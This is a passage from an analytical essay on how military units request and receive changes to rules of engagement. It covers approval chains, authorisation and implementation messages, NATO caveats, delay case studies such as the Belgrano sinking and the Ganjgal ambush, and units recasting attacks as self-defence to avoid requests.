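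### The filter on the way up

Intermediate headquarters are often better placed than the Secretary to deal with a request. They may know that the battalion already has the authority, or that the obstacle is a restriction they imposed and can lift. They may also know of a neighbouring unit that could do the job. Requests that get through have the backing of several commanders, which gives the Secretary some reason to take them seriously.

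The drawback is that refusals add up. If three headquarters in a chain each independently forward four out of five sound requests, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51) reach the top, even though no single headquarters has been very strict. Senior officials may then take the small number of requests as evidence that the rules work well. Commanders in the middle also have a reason to lean towards refusal, because forwarding a weak request may irritate a superior, while stopping a good one rarely gets them into trouble.

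Sending higher officials a copy of the request helps a little. In the US sample request for pepper spray, the task force commander copied the message to the Secretary, who could therefore have learned of it even if the combatant commander had refused. But officials who receive a copy for information don't have to act on it, and a busy office probably reads few such copies closely. Having each headquarters report the requests it refuses, with reasons, would be more reliable. The Department of Defense does not require this in its public procedures.

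Some officials have a say in the rules but cannot approve them. When US forces evacuate an embassy, the combatant commander has to coordinate the rules with the ambassador, who is responsible for the evacuation. The military chain of command still gives final approval.

Commanders sometimes try to approve requests they have no authority to approve. The NATO Legal Gazette's *Articles Collection for the NATO Legal Advisor Course* (2016) describes a special operations exercise in which boats came under small-arms fire from a suspect ship. The boat crews asked for an air strike to sink it, though nobody knew whether there were innocent passengers on board. The commander of the special operations headquarters was willing to let the leader on the scene order the strike. But because of the risk to civilians, only someone much higher in NATO's chain of command could authorize it, and the exercise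 staff paused the exercise to explain this. The headquarters' legal adviser had already correctly objected to the strike, but the headquarters staff had not listened because the adviser was new and inexperienced.

### Possible answers

The approval authority replies with an authorisation message, which Cole and colleagues call a ROEAUTH. Despite its name, superiors also use it for refusals. They can give five kinds of answer:

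- A grant of everything the commander asked for.
- A refusal, which may be final or only for the time being.
- A partial grant, which approves some of the requested rules and refuses others.
- A limited grant, which approves a rule only until a certain date, inside a certain area or against certain targets. In one US sample message, a combatant commander applies a measure to US merchant ships only.
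- A grant as a retained rule, which still needs a named commander's approval.

Nobody has to remember to cancel a grant that has an end date, but a unit that loses track of the date will be acting without authority once the grant expires.

With a retained rule, the superior can settle the legal and policy questions in advance and let crews train with the rule, while keeping the final decision. The named commander may approve use of the rule case by case, or for a set period, area or mission.

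The sanctions force in the Sanremo sample has two retained rules. If one of its captains meets a freighter that seems to be breaking the sanctions, the captain may order it to change course and may fire warning shots if it refuses. The captain needs approval from the commander of the operation to fire at the freighter to disable it. Boarding it without the crew's cooperation requires approval from the commander of the multinational force, one level higher. A single chase can therefore require approvals from two headquarters, even though both rules are already on the captain's list.

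### The Sanremo reply

In the sample, the commander of the multinational force grants rule 20 D, which covers countering force used against the mission, and refuses rule 50 F, which covers entering neighbouring Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling.

The reply has the same five paragraphs as the request. The superior announces the decision in paragraph 1 and gives the full text of 20 D in paragraph 2. The superior cancels nothing in paragraph 3, and in paragraph 4 lists the eight older rules that remain in force. In paragraph 5 the superior explains that 50 F is refused "at this time" because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action.

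It makes sense for a superior to make the decision, because the naval commander can see the smugglers but may know nothing about the diplomacy, which a warship in Bravo's waters could ruin. The reply would be more useful if it also included a time to ask again. Without one, the commander has to guess how long the diplomacy will last, and may ask too often or wait too long.

The superior also doesn't clarify whether 20 D covers warships that obstruct the patrol without using force. The message format allows amplification, a line of guidance attached to a rule, and the superior could have used it to settle the question.

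Paragraph 1 mistakenly lists rule 20 C as authorised. The commander asked for 20 D, and the superior grants it in the next paragraph. The force has had 20 C, a general permission to use force for the mission, from the start. A captain who read only paragraph 1 would conclude that nothing had changed.

A careful reader can catch the error because the message contains the full list of rules. Rule 20 C appears in paragraph 4 among the older rules, so it cannot be the new one, and paragraph 2 gives 20 D in full. If the superior had replied with only a rule number, the reader would have had nothing to check it against. An error in the other direction could have sent a ship into Bravo's waters.

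Readers can also check the list for omissions, because every rule in force before the message should appear either in paragraph 3, as cancelled, or in paragraph 4, as continuing. In the sample, the force had eight rules, the superior cancels none, and all eight continue. Adding 20 D brings the total to nine. If a rule appeared in neither paragraph, someone probably left it out by accident. The next drafter might well copy the shorter list, and under a restrictive default the force would lose an authority that nobody had decided to take away.

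### The implementation message

The commander of the operation then passes the answer to the ships in an implementation message, or ROEIMP. This is a separate step because the commander may add guidance or restrictions, or withhold a rule that the superior has authorised. A captain who sees a copy of the authorisation should therefore wait for the implementation message before using 20 D.

In the sample, the commander passes on the whole answer, including the correct number of the new rule, the refusal of 50 F and the reason for it. Captains who watch smugglers escape into Bravo's waters every night will want to know whether anyone has asked for permission to follow them. Once they know the refusal is temporary and has to do with diplomacy, they have less reason to think headquarters has forgotten them.

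This message has a mistake too. Its subject line reads "ROEAUTH Serial One", the same as the superior's reply, when it should read ROEIMP. A clerk who files messages by subject could easily discard one as a duplicate. Little would be lost here, because both messages contain the same rules. But if the commander had withheld 20 D, a ship that kept the wrong message would believe it had an authority that it didn't.

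US commanders also add their own measures as they pass rules down. The *Rules of Engagement* chapter of the US military lawyers' handbook advises them to keep strategy, tactics, weapon safety procedures and long restatements of the law out of the rules. Once a tactic is in the rules, subordinates may need permission to change it when the situation changes. The chapter also recommends rules that troops can understand, remember and apply under stress. For the same reason, under the US planning steps, staffs consider plain-language versions, cards for soldiers and translations for coalition partners.

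### Narrowing and widening

Commanders may narrow the rules they receive from above but never widen them, so a unit can do only what every level above it permits.

The main argument for this asymmetry is that a superior has to be able to rely on a limit. A government that promises a neighbour to keep aircraft away from their border cannot honour that promise if any colonel can make an exception. But subordinates often have good local reasons to be more careful than the rules require. For example, a commander whose troops are new to a weapon may want to keep it locked up until they have trained with it.

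Narrowing is also risky, because each level tends to add a margin of safety. Suppose the Secretary lets ships patrol as close as 12 nautical miles to a coast. The combatant commander raises the minimum to 15, the task force commander raises it to 20, and the captain stays 25 miles out. Each decision is reasonable, but the ship is now more than twice as far away as the Secretary intended, and perhaps too far to see anything.

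The Secretary can notice such a build-up only if US commanders report restrictions as required. When time is critical, the commander notifies the Secretary and the Chairman at the same time, or the Secretary first if that is impossible. Combatant commanders must also report the supplemental measures they adopt on their own authority.

The Secretary needs to know about restrictions. Otherwise, the Secretary may order a mission that the unit cannot carry out, or assure the President or an ally that US forces will protect people whom they no longer have permission to protect. If the mission goes badly, officials may blame the troops or the plan because the Secretary's rules look permissive. They may also widen those rules, which won't help if a lower headquarters imposed the restriction.

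The Secretary can also overrule a restriction that defeats the purpose of a measure, but only after hearing about it. The handbook chapter notes that some superiors prevent the problem by forbidding lower levels to change or restrict certain rules. This makes sense when a force has to act uniformly, but it keeps the commander from adapting those rules to local conditions.

It is hard to judge from the public record how faithfully commanders report their restrictions. A captain who stays 25 miles out from habit may not think of it as a restriction, and so may not report it.

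### Keeping everyone on the current rules

Every change creates a risk that part of the force will keep using the old rules. The Department of Defense makes staffs responsible for ensuring that the whole force uses only the latest serial (the most recent numbered message). It also requires commands to post the current rules on suitably classified websites and to classify the rules at the lowest level possible, so that more of the troops who need them can read them.

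Two sample messages in the US instruction show what can go wrong when a ship misses an update. In authorisation serial one, US forces must stay at least 50 nautical miles from the coasts of Yellow and Purple, two fictional allies in a border conflict. By serial two the conflict has calmed down, but a third country, Orange, may try to restart it. The combatant commander now wants US forces to keep Orange's forces in sight, and lifts the 50-mile limit. A ship that missed serial two would still stay 50 miles out and might fail to keep Orange's forces in sight.

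A unit that misses a new restriction can do much more harm. If the Secretary ends a declaration that a force is hostile, for example because of a ceasefire, a patrol still following the old rules may attack its members on sight. Even if the soldiers acted in good faith, people will have died in an unauthorised attack, and the ceasefire may collapse.

Even someone who has the latest message can mistake a cancelled restriction for a current one if they don't know the format by heart. In serial two, the commander puts cancelled measures in paragraph 4 without labelling them as cancelled. One of them, measure 257, has the words "remain outside" 50 nautical miles of the coasts, which look like an order. The commander explains only in paragraph 6 that the limit no longer applies. The Sanremo format is safer in this respect because every paragraph has a heading.

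Soldiers mostly rely on pocket cards, which are short, unclassified summaries of the rules. When the rules change, the handbook chapter suggests either printing new cards in a different colour and collecting and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card. A different colour lets a sergeant see at a glance who still has the old card. A date works only if the soldier knows the latest one. If planners already know how the rules will change in later phases of an operation, they should put the rules for all the phases on one card.

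The chapter recommends refresher training along with the new cards, because a soldier in a crisis has no time to read a card and will do what training has made automatic. Troops who have practised one rule for months may keep following it after the card is replaced.

### Approval and caveats in NATO

In an alliance, the approval authority may be a committee of governments. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the North Atlantic Council, where all member countries are represented, authorises the rules of engagement when it approves the plan for an operation. Commanders at any level may request and justify a change through their chain of command, but the Council remains responsible for authorising changes. Because the Council decides by consensus, a single government can block a rule that all the others want.

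NATO's Military Committee sets out the detailed guidance in a separate document. The 2025 doctrine cites it as MC 0362/2, while an article in the 2016 NATO Legal Gazette collection cites MC 362/1. Staff officers who learned the procedure from older course material should check what they know against the newer document.

Even after the Council gives its approval, governments attach national caveats, which restrict how a NATO commander may use their forces. A caveat may keep troops out of part of a country, forbid them to use deadly force to protect property, or exclude them from a particular mission. In one unusual case, two countries would not provide close air support to friendly troops in combat if the air controller on the ground came from a country that had not ratified a certain protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

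Thomas Randall, who spent nine years as legal adviser to NATO's top military commander in Europe, explains in the same collection why these restrictions prevail. Governments lend their units to NATO but keep national command of them, and only governments have laws and courts to enforce their orders. If a NATO order conflicts with a national one, the troops follow the national one. Some headquarters have "red-card" holders, senior national officers who can keep their own country's forces out of an action the NATO commander has ordered.

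Some NATO officers regard caveats as a nuisance, while others think many operations would be impossible without them. There are good reasons for the second view. If a government objected to a rule but could not make an exception for its own troops, it would have to block the rule for everyone or stay out of the operation. Caveats let the Council agree on fairly broad rules that each government can narrow for its own forces.

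The commander above has to know about the restriction, just as when US commanders restrict the Secretary's rules. The 2025 doctrine says it is imperative for contingents to give early notice of their caveats. Randall describes what happened in Afghanistan without such openness. The Council had unanimously agreed on rules for handing detainees over to the Afghan authorities, but one country handed over nobody for weeks. When Randall and a four-star general asked its military representative why, he replied that he had no authority to answer. This is one insider's account, though Randall was present for the exchange, and he does not name the country.

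Twice a year, NATO's European military headquarters compiled a classified report of the caveats it knew of, with charts that listed them by country. Cole and colleagues provide a public sample of such a chart, or matrix, for a naval force from four countries. The table below contains most of it; "with permission" means the ship must first ask a higher authority.

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
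|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend other nations' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With permission |
| Fire warning shots | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fire to disable a ship | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Search and detain people | With permission | No | No | With permission |
| Board a ship that cooperates | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship that does not comply | No | No | No | Yes |

A commander can use the matrix to decide where to put each ship. Nation B's ship can fire warning shots at a smuggler, but if the smuggler keeps going, another ship has to take over. Nation A's ship could disable the smuggler once a higher authority agrees. No ship except Nation D's can board a vessel, even if the crew cooperates, so the commander should keep Nation D's ship close to the busiest smuggling route. If it leaves to refuel, the rest of the force can follow smugglers but cannot board them.

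## Delays in getting an answer, and what they cost

A unit can write a good request, get it past every headquarters above it, and still receive the answer too late for it to help. The delay begins when a commander first needs the authority, which may be well before anyone writes a request. It ends when the people who will use the authority have a message they can read. Few public records give times for every step from the first to the last. Britain has one of the best, because members of Parliament spent years asking ministers for the exact times of a single decision.

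### The General Belgrano, May 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain sent a naval task force to retake them. From 30 April, British forces could attack Argentine military ships and aircraft inside a Total Exclusion Zone that reached 200 nautical miles from the islands. Their rules outside the zone were narrower. Submarines could attack Argentina's aircraft carrier there under certain conditions, but not the cruiser General Belgrano.

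Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British battle group, wanted a submarine to sink the cruiser, but he had no authority to order it. Only the War Cabinet, a small group of ministers under Margaret Thatcher, could change the rules of engagement. The submarines answered to Vice Admiral Peter Herbert at Northwood, the fleet's headquarters near London, according to the official despatch in The London Gazette.

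One of them, HMS Conqueror, had been looking for the cruiser since 30 April. A history of the sinking published by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, quotes at length from the attack report of Conqueror's captain, Chris Wreford-Brown. By the morning of 1 May he had orders to attack as soon as the rules allowed. Early that afternoon he identified the Belgrano, which was refuelling from a tanker and accompanied by two destroyers. His first attempts to report her position failed, but the news reached Woodward before evening, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament.

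Early on 2 May, Woodward concluded that the Argentine carrier had slipped past the submarines to the north and that the Belgrano was coming round from the south to complete a pincer. He feared being attacked by Exocet anti-ship missiles from one side and bombers from the other at the same time. If he lost either of his two carriers, Britain would have to abandon the operation. The Belgrano was also near the Burdwood Bank, shallow water where Conqueror could not follow her without a high risk of discovery.

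Woodward thought changing the rules the normal way would take hours, which was too long, so he sent the submarine Conqueror a top-priority signal ordering an attack. He could not reach the submarine directly, so the signal had to pass through Northwood, where Herbert's staff read it and did not send it on. Woodward had expected this. By GCHQ's account, he went well beyond his authority to force a quick decision in London, and the signal led to an emergency meeting of the War Cabinet at Chequers, the prime minister's country house.

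*Decision to sink the Belgrano*, an extract from Thatcher's memoirs (1993), casts a little doubt on the last part of this. Ministers and service chiefs often came to Chequers for lunch and discussions on Sundays during the war, and 2 May was a Sunday, so many of them would probably have been there anyway. The signal may have moved the cruiser to the top of the agenda, or Admiral Fieldhouse, the fleet's commander-in-chief, might have raised the matter without it.

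Thatcher took seven people aside. The meeting lasted twenty minutes, according to The Guardian. By Thatcher's account, they agreed that British forces could attack any Argentine naval vessel on the same terms as the carrier, which was more than Woodward had asked for. No.10's *Falklands* (2012), the archive entry for the official record, puts the conversation at 12.45 pm. In London time, the whole sequence went roughly like this:

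| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May, about 2 pm | Conqueror identifies the Belgrano |
| 1 May, afternoon | Woodward receives the sighting report |
| 2 May, early morning | Woodward signals his attack order, and Northwood does not relay it |
| 12.45 to 1 pm | Ministers change the rules |
| 1.30 pm | Northwood sends the change to Conqueror |
| Soon after 3 pm | Conqueror receives a garbled copy |
| About 5 pm | Conqueror has a clean copy |
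| 7.57 pm | Conqueror fires three torpedoes |

Two of the torpedoes hit, and 323 Argentine sailors died.

Ministers took very little of this time. After they had decided, Northwood took half an hour to send the order, and it was another three and a half hours before Conqueror had a readable copy. The submarine was deep for the first part of that wait, following the cruiser. When it came up to read its signals, its wireless mast, damaged by rough seas in late April, produced only garbled text. Wreford-Brown told GCHQ that with working equipment he would have had the message in a few minutes.

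The longest delay came before Woodward asked for anything. He knew on the afternoon of 1 May that Conqueror had found the cruiser, but he didn't ask for the change until the next morning. Thatcher, in *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)*, explained that the worrying signs about the Argentine fleet's movements appeared only on 2 May. That explanation is reasonable, but the Burdwood Bank was already on the charts, and Woodward could have asked on the evening of 1 May for contingent approval to attack if the cruiser approached it.

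Meanwhile, the Argentine admiral had postponed his attack, partly because the wind was too light for his bombers to take off with a full load, and had turned his ships west to wait for better weather. The British did not learn his reasons until after the sinking. Critics have emphasized the cruiser's course. According to *Ship sunk to keep war going, says book*, a newspaper report on one of their books, they cite crew members who said the cruiser had been sailing away from the task force for ten hours.

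Admiral Terence Lewin, the head of the British armed forces, replied that the Belgrano's direction didn't matter, since the ship might have been waiting to attack at night. Enrique Molina Pico, a later head of the Argentine navy, largely agreed, writing in 2005 that the turn away was only momentary and that the ship was still a danger to the British. He had no obvious motive to excuse the British, so this is fairly strong evidence that the approval still made sense when Conqueror used it. Even so, the ministers had based their decision on a pincer movement that was no longer under way.

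The order would also have been hard to reverse. Lewin (1984) pointed out that a second signal could have taken hours to reach the submarine, as the first had. A slow link to the unit delays a cancellation as much as a grant of authority, which is a reason to put conditions or an end date in the original message.

Woodward's account is good evidence of why he sent his signal, but much weaker evidence that the signal saved any time. Conqueror was deep for eight and a half hours before coming up to read her messages at about 3 pm. She trailed a wire aerial that could pick up some signals, but if the broadcast could not reach her at that depth, a decision made at breakfast would have reached her no sooner than one made at lunch. In a lecture in October 1982, which Thatcher quoted in her letter, Woodward said he had "sought" a major change to the rules. The quoted passage does not mention the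 attack order.

Lawrence Freedman's official history of the war bears on whether the cruiser was a threat. Belgrano Inquiry's *A Fabricated ‘Official History’ by Freedman* summarises it as maintaining that the Belgrano had orders to move to a position from which to prepare an attack on the task force, and rejects that claim. GCHQ reproduces an intercepted order that supports Freedman on the general point. The order sent the cruiser's group south of the Burdwood Bank to look for British ships and attack targets of opportunity.

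The signal was also dangerous unless someone at Northwood stopped it. If a duty officer had relayed it as routine traffic, Wreford-Brown, who already had orders to attack when the rules allowed, might have taken it as proof that they now did. A request saying that Conqueror could lose the cruiser within hours would have conveyed the same urgency without that risk. The Guardian reported that many observers in Whitehall suspected the Navy of wanting to "bounce" ministers into a decision. Officials who suspect this are likely to trust the next urgent message less. Woodward at least had not exhausted their patience, since he sought a major change only once in the campaign.

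### Afghanistan, autumn 2001

Conqueror could follow her target for more than a day, but American aircrews over Afghanistan in 2001 often had far less time. Grant (2002), in *An Air War Like No Other*, found that they received their targets after take-off 80 percent of the time. When planners choose a target days ahead, lawyers and commanders can settle their questions before take-off. In this campaign, they often had to settle them while the aircraft was in the air, before the target left or the fuel ran out.

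Many strikes needed approval from US Central Command. In *Air Power Against Terror*, a RAND study of the war in Afghanistan, Lambeth (2005) blames strict rules of engagement for a "target-approval bottleneck" there. He considers it perhaps the most serious inefficiency of the war and writes that many important but fleeting chances to attack were lost. The bottleneck was part of a wider disagreement with Central Command over how best to use air power. The campaign was most intense from October 2001 to January 2002, so the pattern he describes lasted for months.

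Partly reducing a long delay may not help much. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of the remaining targets disappear every fifteen minutes, so the share left after *t* minutes is 0.5^(*t*/15). If approval takes an hour, about 6 percent of targets are left when it arrives, and cutting the wait to 45 minutes raises this only to about 13 percent. But if approval takes 20 minutes, about 40 percent are left, and the same fifteen-minute cut raises the share to about 79 percent. A headquarters that shortens a very long delay may therefore see little benefit at first and wrongly conclude that speed doesn't matter.

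Lambeth's complaint involves two problems. Strict rules cause refusals, and they also cause delays by sending more decisions to a headquarters that can handle only so many at once. A commander can defend the refusals as deliberate, because whoever made the rules strict presumably accepted that some enemies would escape in return for fewer strikes on the wrong people and less damage to support for the war. The delays are harder to defend. If a crew is refused within two minutes, it can look for another target, but a crew that hears nothing for forty minutes may lose both.

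The harm done by the delays is also hard to measure, because nobody can check afterwards who was in a car that drove away. Some of the lost targets were probably who the crews thought they were, and others may have been civilians.

### Ganjgal, September 2009

On 8 September 2009, about ninety Afghan soldiers and border police, with about a dozen American trainers, went up a valley in eastern Afghanistan to search the village of Ganjgal and meet its elders. Insurgents ambushed them just after dawn. A reporter from the McClatchy news service was with the column and later obtained a summary of the military's investigation. McClatchy's story, carried by Truthout as *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, gives the times of the main events.

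The column needed artillery and helicopters, and a battalion command post at a nearby base controlled its access to both. A sergeant there and an Air Force controller tried to send help early in the fight. Officers above them overruled them, according to the summary quoted in *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010). The guns fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and nobody authorised another from 6.39 am until 4.15 pm.

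A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer refused to send it because the requests had not gone through his brigade headquarters and the gunship was assigned to another operation. The investigators called this decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" but said its consequences were devastating. Air support took more than an hour to get proper approval and arrive, and the investigators thought it highly probable that three Marines and a Navy medic died during that time. An American soldier died of his wounds a month later, and the Afghans lost eight soldiers and an interpreter.

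The base commander was on leave that morning and his deputy was elsewhere. The two majors who were the senior officers present kept leaving the operations centre, and for more than four hours after the shooting started they left a captain who had already worked the night shift in charge of it. One of the majors told investigators that he refused further artillery because he didn't know where the friendly troops were, the village was close, and the radio calls were garbled or incomplete. The investigators accepted that radio traffic had caused some confusion but did not think it could explain more than nine hours without a single round.

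Christopher Amore, a lawyer who had led an Army platoon in Iraq, blames the rules in a 2013 law journal article, also called *Rules of Engagement*. He argues that General McChrystal's directive on civilian casualties, issued two months before the ambush, taught officers to hold their fire even when troops were in mortal danger. His best evidence is a television interview with Dakota Meyer, a Marine who survived the fight. Meyer said he heard the command post tell Lieutenant Michael Johnson that his target was too close to the village. Johnson answered that he would die without the artillery, and he was killed in the ambush.

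The investigators concluded that the directive was not the cause. Its text explicitly let commanders protect their troops when they had no other option. Amore replies that although one reprimanded officer denied feeling constrained by the rules, the investigators still found a perception of constraint in the minds of "leaders". According to *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010), the investigators wrote that the ambushed troops blamed the directive. If the "leaders" who felt constrained were mainly among those troops, the perception explains the troops' anger better than it explains why officers in the command post refused them.

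The officer refused the helicopter for reasons that had nothing to do with civilians, so the rules don't explain that refusal either. It was probably the refusal that mattered most. Colonel Richard Hooker, who led the investigation, later said he firmly believed that early air support would have prevented the deaths. *Ganjgal Report Leaked* (2010) used the investigation's findings to rebut a New York Times opinion piece that had made much the same argument as Amore.

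The investigators have the better case overall, but it is incomplete. The major did give the village as a reason, and a general's emphasis on civilian casualties can influence an officer who doesn't feel constrained by it. A military inquiry also has some incentive to blame a few absent officers rather than a policy the whole command is following. But the investigators also reported something unflattering to the military, an apparent lack of commitment to supporting partner units as strongly as the battalion's own. Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), the official announcement, adds that the right people had not taken part in planning the fire and air support.

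The men in the valley were under attack, and the standing rules already let the battalion defend other US forces nearby, so the men weren't, strictly speaking, asking for a change in the rules. They lacked control of the guns and the helicopter. The right of self-defence lets a unit use its own weapons without asking, but not direct anyone else's. Ganjgal is therefore weak evidence about the formal process for supplemental measures, but much better evidence of what happens when one person's survival depends on another person's approval.

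### Where the time goes

Transmission delays are the easiest to find because messages are timestamped. Conqueror lost about two hours because of a damaged mast. Even with a working mast, the submarine read the broadcast only every two hours on patrol unless it was already near the surface. At Ganjgal, too many people were calling on the same radio network. More approving officers would not have helped in either case. A headquarters can do more by finding out in advance when each unit can receive messages, and by having the unit confirm that it has understood them.

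Staff review takes longer when a request has to pass several desks in turn. At Ganjgal, the officer who refused the helicopter knew that troops were asking for it, but sent nothing because the request had come by the wrong route. Routing requests through the brigade made sense, because a brigade can see which of several fights needs a helicopter most. But making troops under fire start again was probably the slowest way to follow the procedure. The officer could have diverted the helicopter and told the brigade at once, or asked the brigade himself.

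Sometimes a request arrives promptly but the person who can answer it is away. The War Cabinet handled this well on 2 May, when Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, was in America and the others decided without him. The Ganjgal battalion's senior officers had left a tired captain in charge to manage a crisis. In the later war against Islamic State, the US-led coalition had too few officers with the power to approve strikes around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the coalition's commander extended this power to one-star generals in Baghdad and Erbil. There were enough officers to cover the whole day only after his successor extended it to colonels about a year later.

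A superior may ask for more information than the unit can provide. Amore describes a sergeant in Afghanistan whose unit requested artillery while under fire from machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades. Headquarters asked how far away the nearest civilian building was. The sergeant later said that it is difficult to judge distances with bullets flying overhead. Headquarters refused the artillery and agreed to fire smoke to hide the unit, but for safety aimed it a kilometre away, where it was useless.

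Questions like this can also shift danger onto the people who have to answer them. Under McChrystal's rules, as Amore describes them, pilots could not attack a fixed position until they had seen the enemy firing from it. Some patrol leaders had soldiers briefly expose themselves to draw fire so that a pilot could see it. Superiors should probably ask for a fact only if the answer could change their decision and the unit can get it without much added risk.

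Fear of blame is the hardest cause of delay to prove, since an officer who delays out of fear will usually give another reason. But officers have a clear incentive to refuse or delay, because a strike that kills civilians will lead to an inquiry, while a refusal or another question usually won't, since the troops usually survive. Ganjgal was unusual because five Americans died and a reporter was there.

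Commanders can also stop asking. Amore cites a Marine lieutenant who had almost given up requesting air support in firefights because he spent too long justifying it over the radio, and then the aircraft came late or not at all, or the pilots didn't want to drop their bombs. A headquarters counting his requests would have seen fewer of them and might have thought he no longer needed the help.

### What a unit may do while it waits

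While a request is pending, the unit keeps the authority it had before, including its right of self-defence, and must obey the restriction it has asked a superior to lift. It can still do a lot within those limits. While Conqueror waited, she kept contact with the cruiser and stayed undetected, as a unit should if it can. When the approval came, she was close enough to attack within three hours. Her captain never asked for the change himself, according to Hansard (1984), but he already had orders that told him what to do if it came.

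The troops at Ganjgal could not wait as safely. They shot back, which required no permission, and tried to withdraw. According to the citation for Meyer's Medal of Honor, he went into the ambush area five times to bring out Afghan soldiers and look for the missing Americans. When waiting is this dangerous, a unit has good reason to ask for something smaller that a superior can grant at once, such as smoke instead of high explosive, while the larger request is pending. The unit may also be tempted to call an attack self-defence when it isn't.

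A waiting unit also needs to report what has changed, because a superior who approves a request at noon may be relying on a description from dawn. If the target moves or the danger passes, the commander should send an update, and should withdraw the request if the reason for it is gone. The published message formats have no separate place for this, but a short update could go through the same channel as the request.

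The old rules apply until an authorisation message arrives, and a superior's silence does not count as consent. Amore complains that subordinate commanders have no mechanism for widening the rules themselves, even if they think the mission requires it. If the rules reserve a weapon and the commander has asked for it, the weapon stays reserved while the request is unanswered. An unanswered request is easily mistaken for a gap in the rules, which counts as permission under the US permissive default.

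A commander may tell a superior, "I will move to the north bank at six unless you object," and then move if no objection comes. The commander must already have the authority to move and is only giving the superior a chance to stop it, so the superior's silence doesn't grant permission. If the same message announced an attack that the rules forbade, the attack would still be forbidden if the superior said nothing. The sender also couldn't tell a superior who agreed from one who never received the message, and Conqueror's broken mast is a good reason not to treat silence as an answer.

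Superiors can reduce the harm by deciding in advance what should happen when nobody can get the facts in time. General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal, did this in August 2010. Under his directive, a commander who could not tell whether civilians were present had to refuse artillery, except in two classified situations that involved the risk to friendly forces. Hooker drew a different lesson from Ganjgal and wrote that "when in doubt, our bias must be to support troops in contact." Petraeus's position favours civilians and Hooker's favours troops, but under either one an officer can act without asking for more information.

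### Who reports the costs

Almost everything known about these delays comes from people who wanted their requests approved, such as pilots who remember a convoy that escaped and survivors who remember what they heard on the radio. Lambeth writes that chances were "often" lost, but this doesn't show how many requests Central Command answered in time, or how many it was right to refuse. The cases that become public are also unusual, because late answers that make no difference attract no interest. Britain's Parliament investigated the Belgrano because hundreds of men had died and ministers had given inaccurate accounts.

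Official records can make a delay look shorter than it was. In his despatch in The London Gazette, Fieldhouse dates Conqueror's detection of the Belgrano to 2 May, but Thatcher's letter and the submarine's own records date the first sighting to 1 May. A historian relying only on the despatch would miss most of a day, including all the hours in which Woodward could have asked earlier.

Harm from a mistaken approval is much easier to find. Burns, reporting for the Associated Press, describes an investigation into the deaths of five American soldiers and an Afghan in June 2014, after US air and ground forces misunderstood each other. Investigators can work backwards from deaths like these, whereas people saved by a refusal don't know that it saved them.

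Casualty totals can show some of this. Amore cites United Nations figures for the first half of 2010, when McChrystal's directive was in force. Civilian deaths from air attacks by the Afghan government and its allies were 64 percent lower than in the same months of 2009. Refused strikes probably saved some civilians, though no one can identify them. But total civilian casualties rose by 31 percent because insurgents killed and injured many more people, and deaths among NATO troops roughly doubled. Amore concludes that the strict rules let the enemy exploit an over-disciplined force. That is possible, but the United States also sent tens of thousands more troops to Afghanistan in that period, and more fighting would have raised both total civilian casualties and NATO deaths under any rules.

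Occasionally someone sees what a refusal prevented. In Iraq in 2008, Josh McLaughlin was the fire support officer in a command post when insurgents attacked one of his unit's platoons. The platoon asked for an air strike on a mosque it was taking fire from. As he recounts in *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?*, his team repeatedly checked the location with the platoon, matched it to a building on their screens, and got clearance for a 500-pound bomb. Someone higher up called off the strike during the F-16's final approach.

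Helicopters and ground troops won the fight without the bomb, and McLaughlin watched on his screen as the soldiers went in to clear a different mosque. Several mosques in the area fitted the description, and one was too new to appear on his most recent images. The checks had missed the mistake because each one compared the same coordinates with the same outdated picture. McLaughlin doesn't say why his superiors called off the strike, so they may have been lucky. He learned of the mistake only because he was still watching after they called it off.

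## Self-defence claims used in place of a request

A unit that expects a long wait or a refusal may bypass the approval process if its commander can describe an attack meant to advance the mission as self-defence, which needs no permission.

A commander gains little by stretching the meaning of self-defence if a superior answers requests within two minutes and usually agrees, but gains a lot if the answer takes hours or is usually no. A headquarters that tightens its approvals to prevent bad attacks may therefore lead commanders to justify some of those attacks as self-defence, the one category it does not check beforehand.

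Self-defence claims may also get less scrutiny afterwards. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews to study how American, British, French and German troops used self-defence in Afghanistan. Lawyers told Gaston that self-defence incidents were harder to investigate than others because the standards were vague and investigators deferred to soldiers' own sense of the threat.

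A wrong claim of self-defence can be an honest mistake, a stretched rule or a deliberate evasion. A commander may honestly believe that gunmen in a house are about to fire when the house is empty. Another may have the facts right but treat a danger that is days away as imminent. A third may know that the threat isn't imminent and claim that it is to avoid requesting wider authority. All three can get people killed, but better cameras will help only with the honest mistake. Stretching and evasion can also be hard to tell apart, since someone who stretches a definition every day may stop noticing that they are doing it.

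### Room in the US wording

*Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) reports that the US standing rules first included a sentence letting a threat count as imminent without being immediate in their 2005 version. Corn, an Army colonel and lawyer, had worked on a draft revision of the rules. The older standard came from a dispute in 1837, when British troops burned the steamer *Caroline* on the American side of the Niagara River. The US Secretary of State demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". NATO's definition is still close to this standard.

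The difference matters most for indirect threats. A French commander told Gaston about a shepherd in Afghanistan who used a phone to report the position of convoys leaving a nearby base. The commander would not have ordered anyone to shoot the shepherd, but thought many other international forces would have fired.

Hostile intent includes threatening to impede a unit's mission, so a commander whose mission is to take a valley could describe almost the whole attack as self-defence against anyone who plans to resist.

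The President or the Secretary of Defense can authorize US forces to defend a partner force, which further widens what counts as self-defence. If the partner attacks a village and the enemy shoots back, US aircraft may then bomb the enemy in the partner's defence. They can support a whole offensive this way without anyone approving an offensive strike. Nobody has to lie to do this, because each strike may really protect people under fire.

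### Corn's diagnosis and repair

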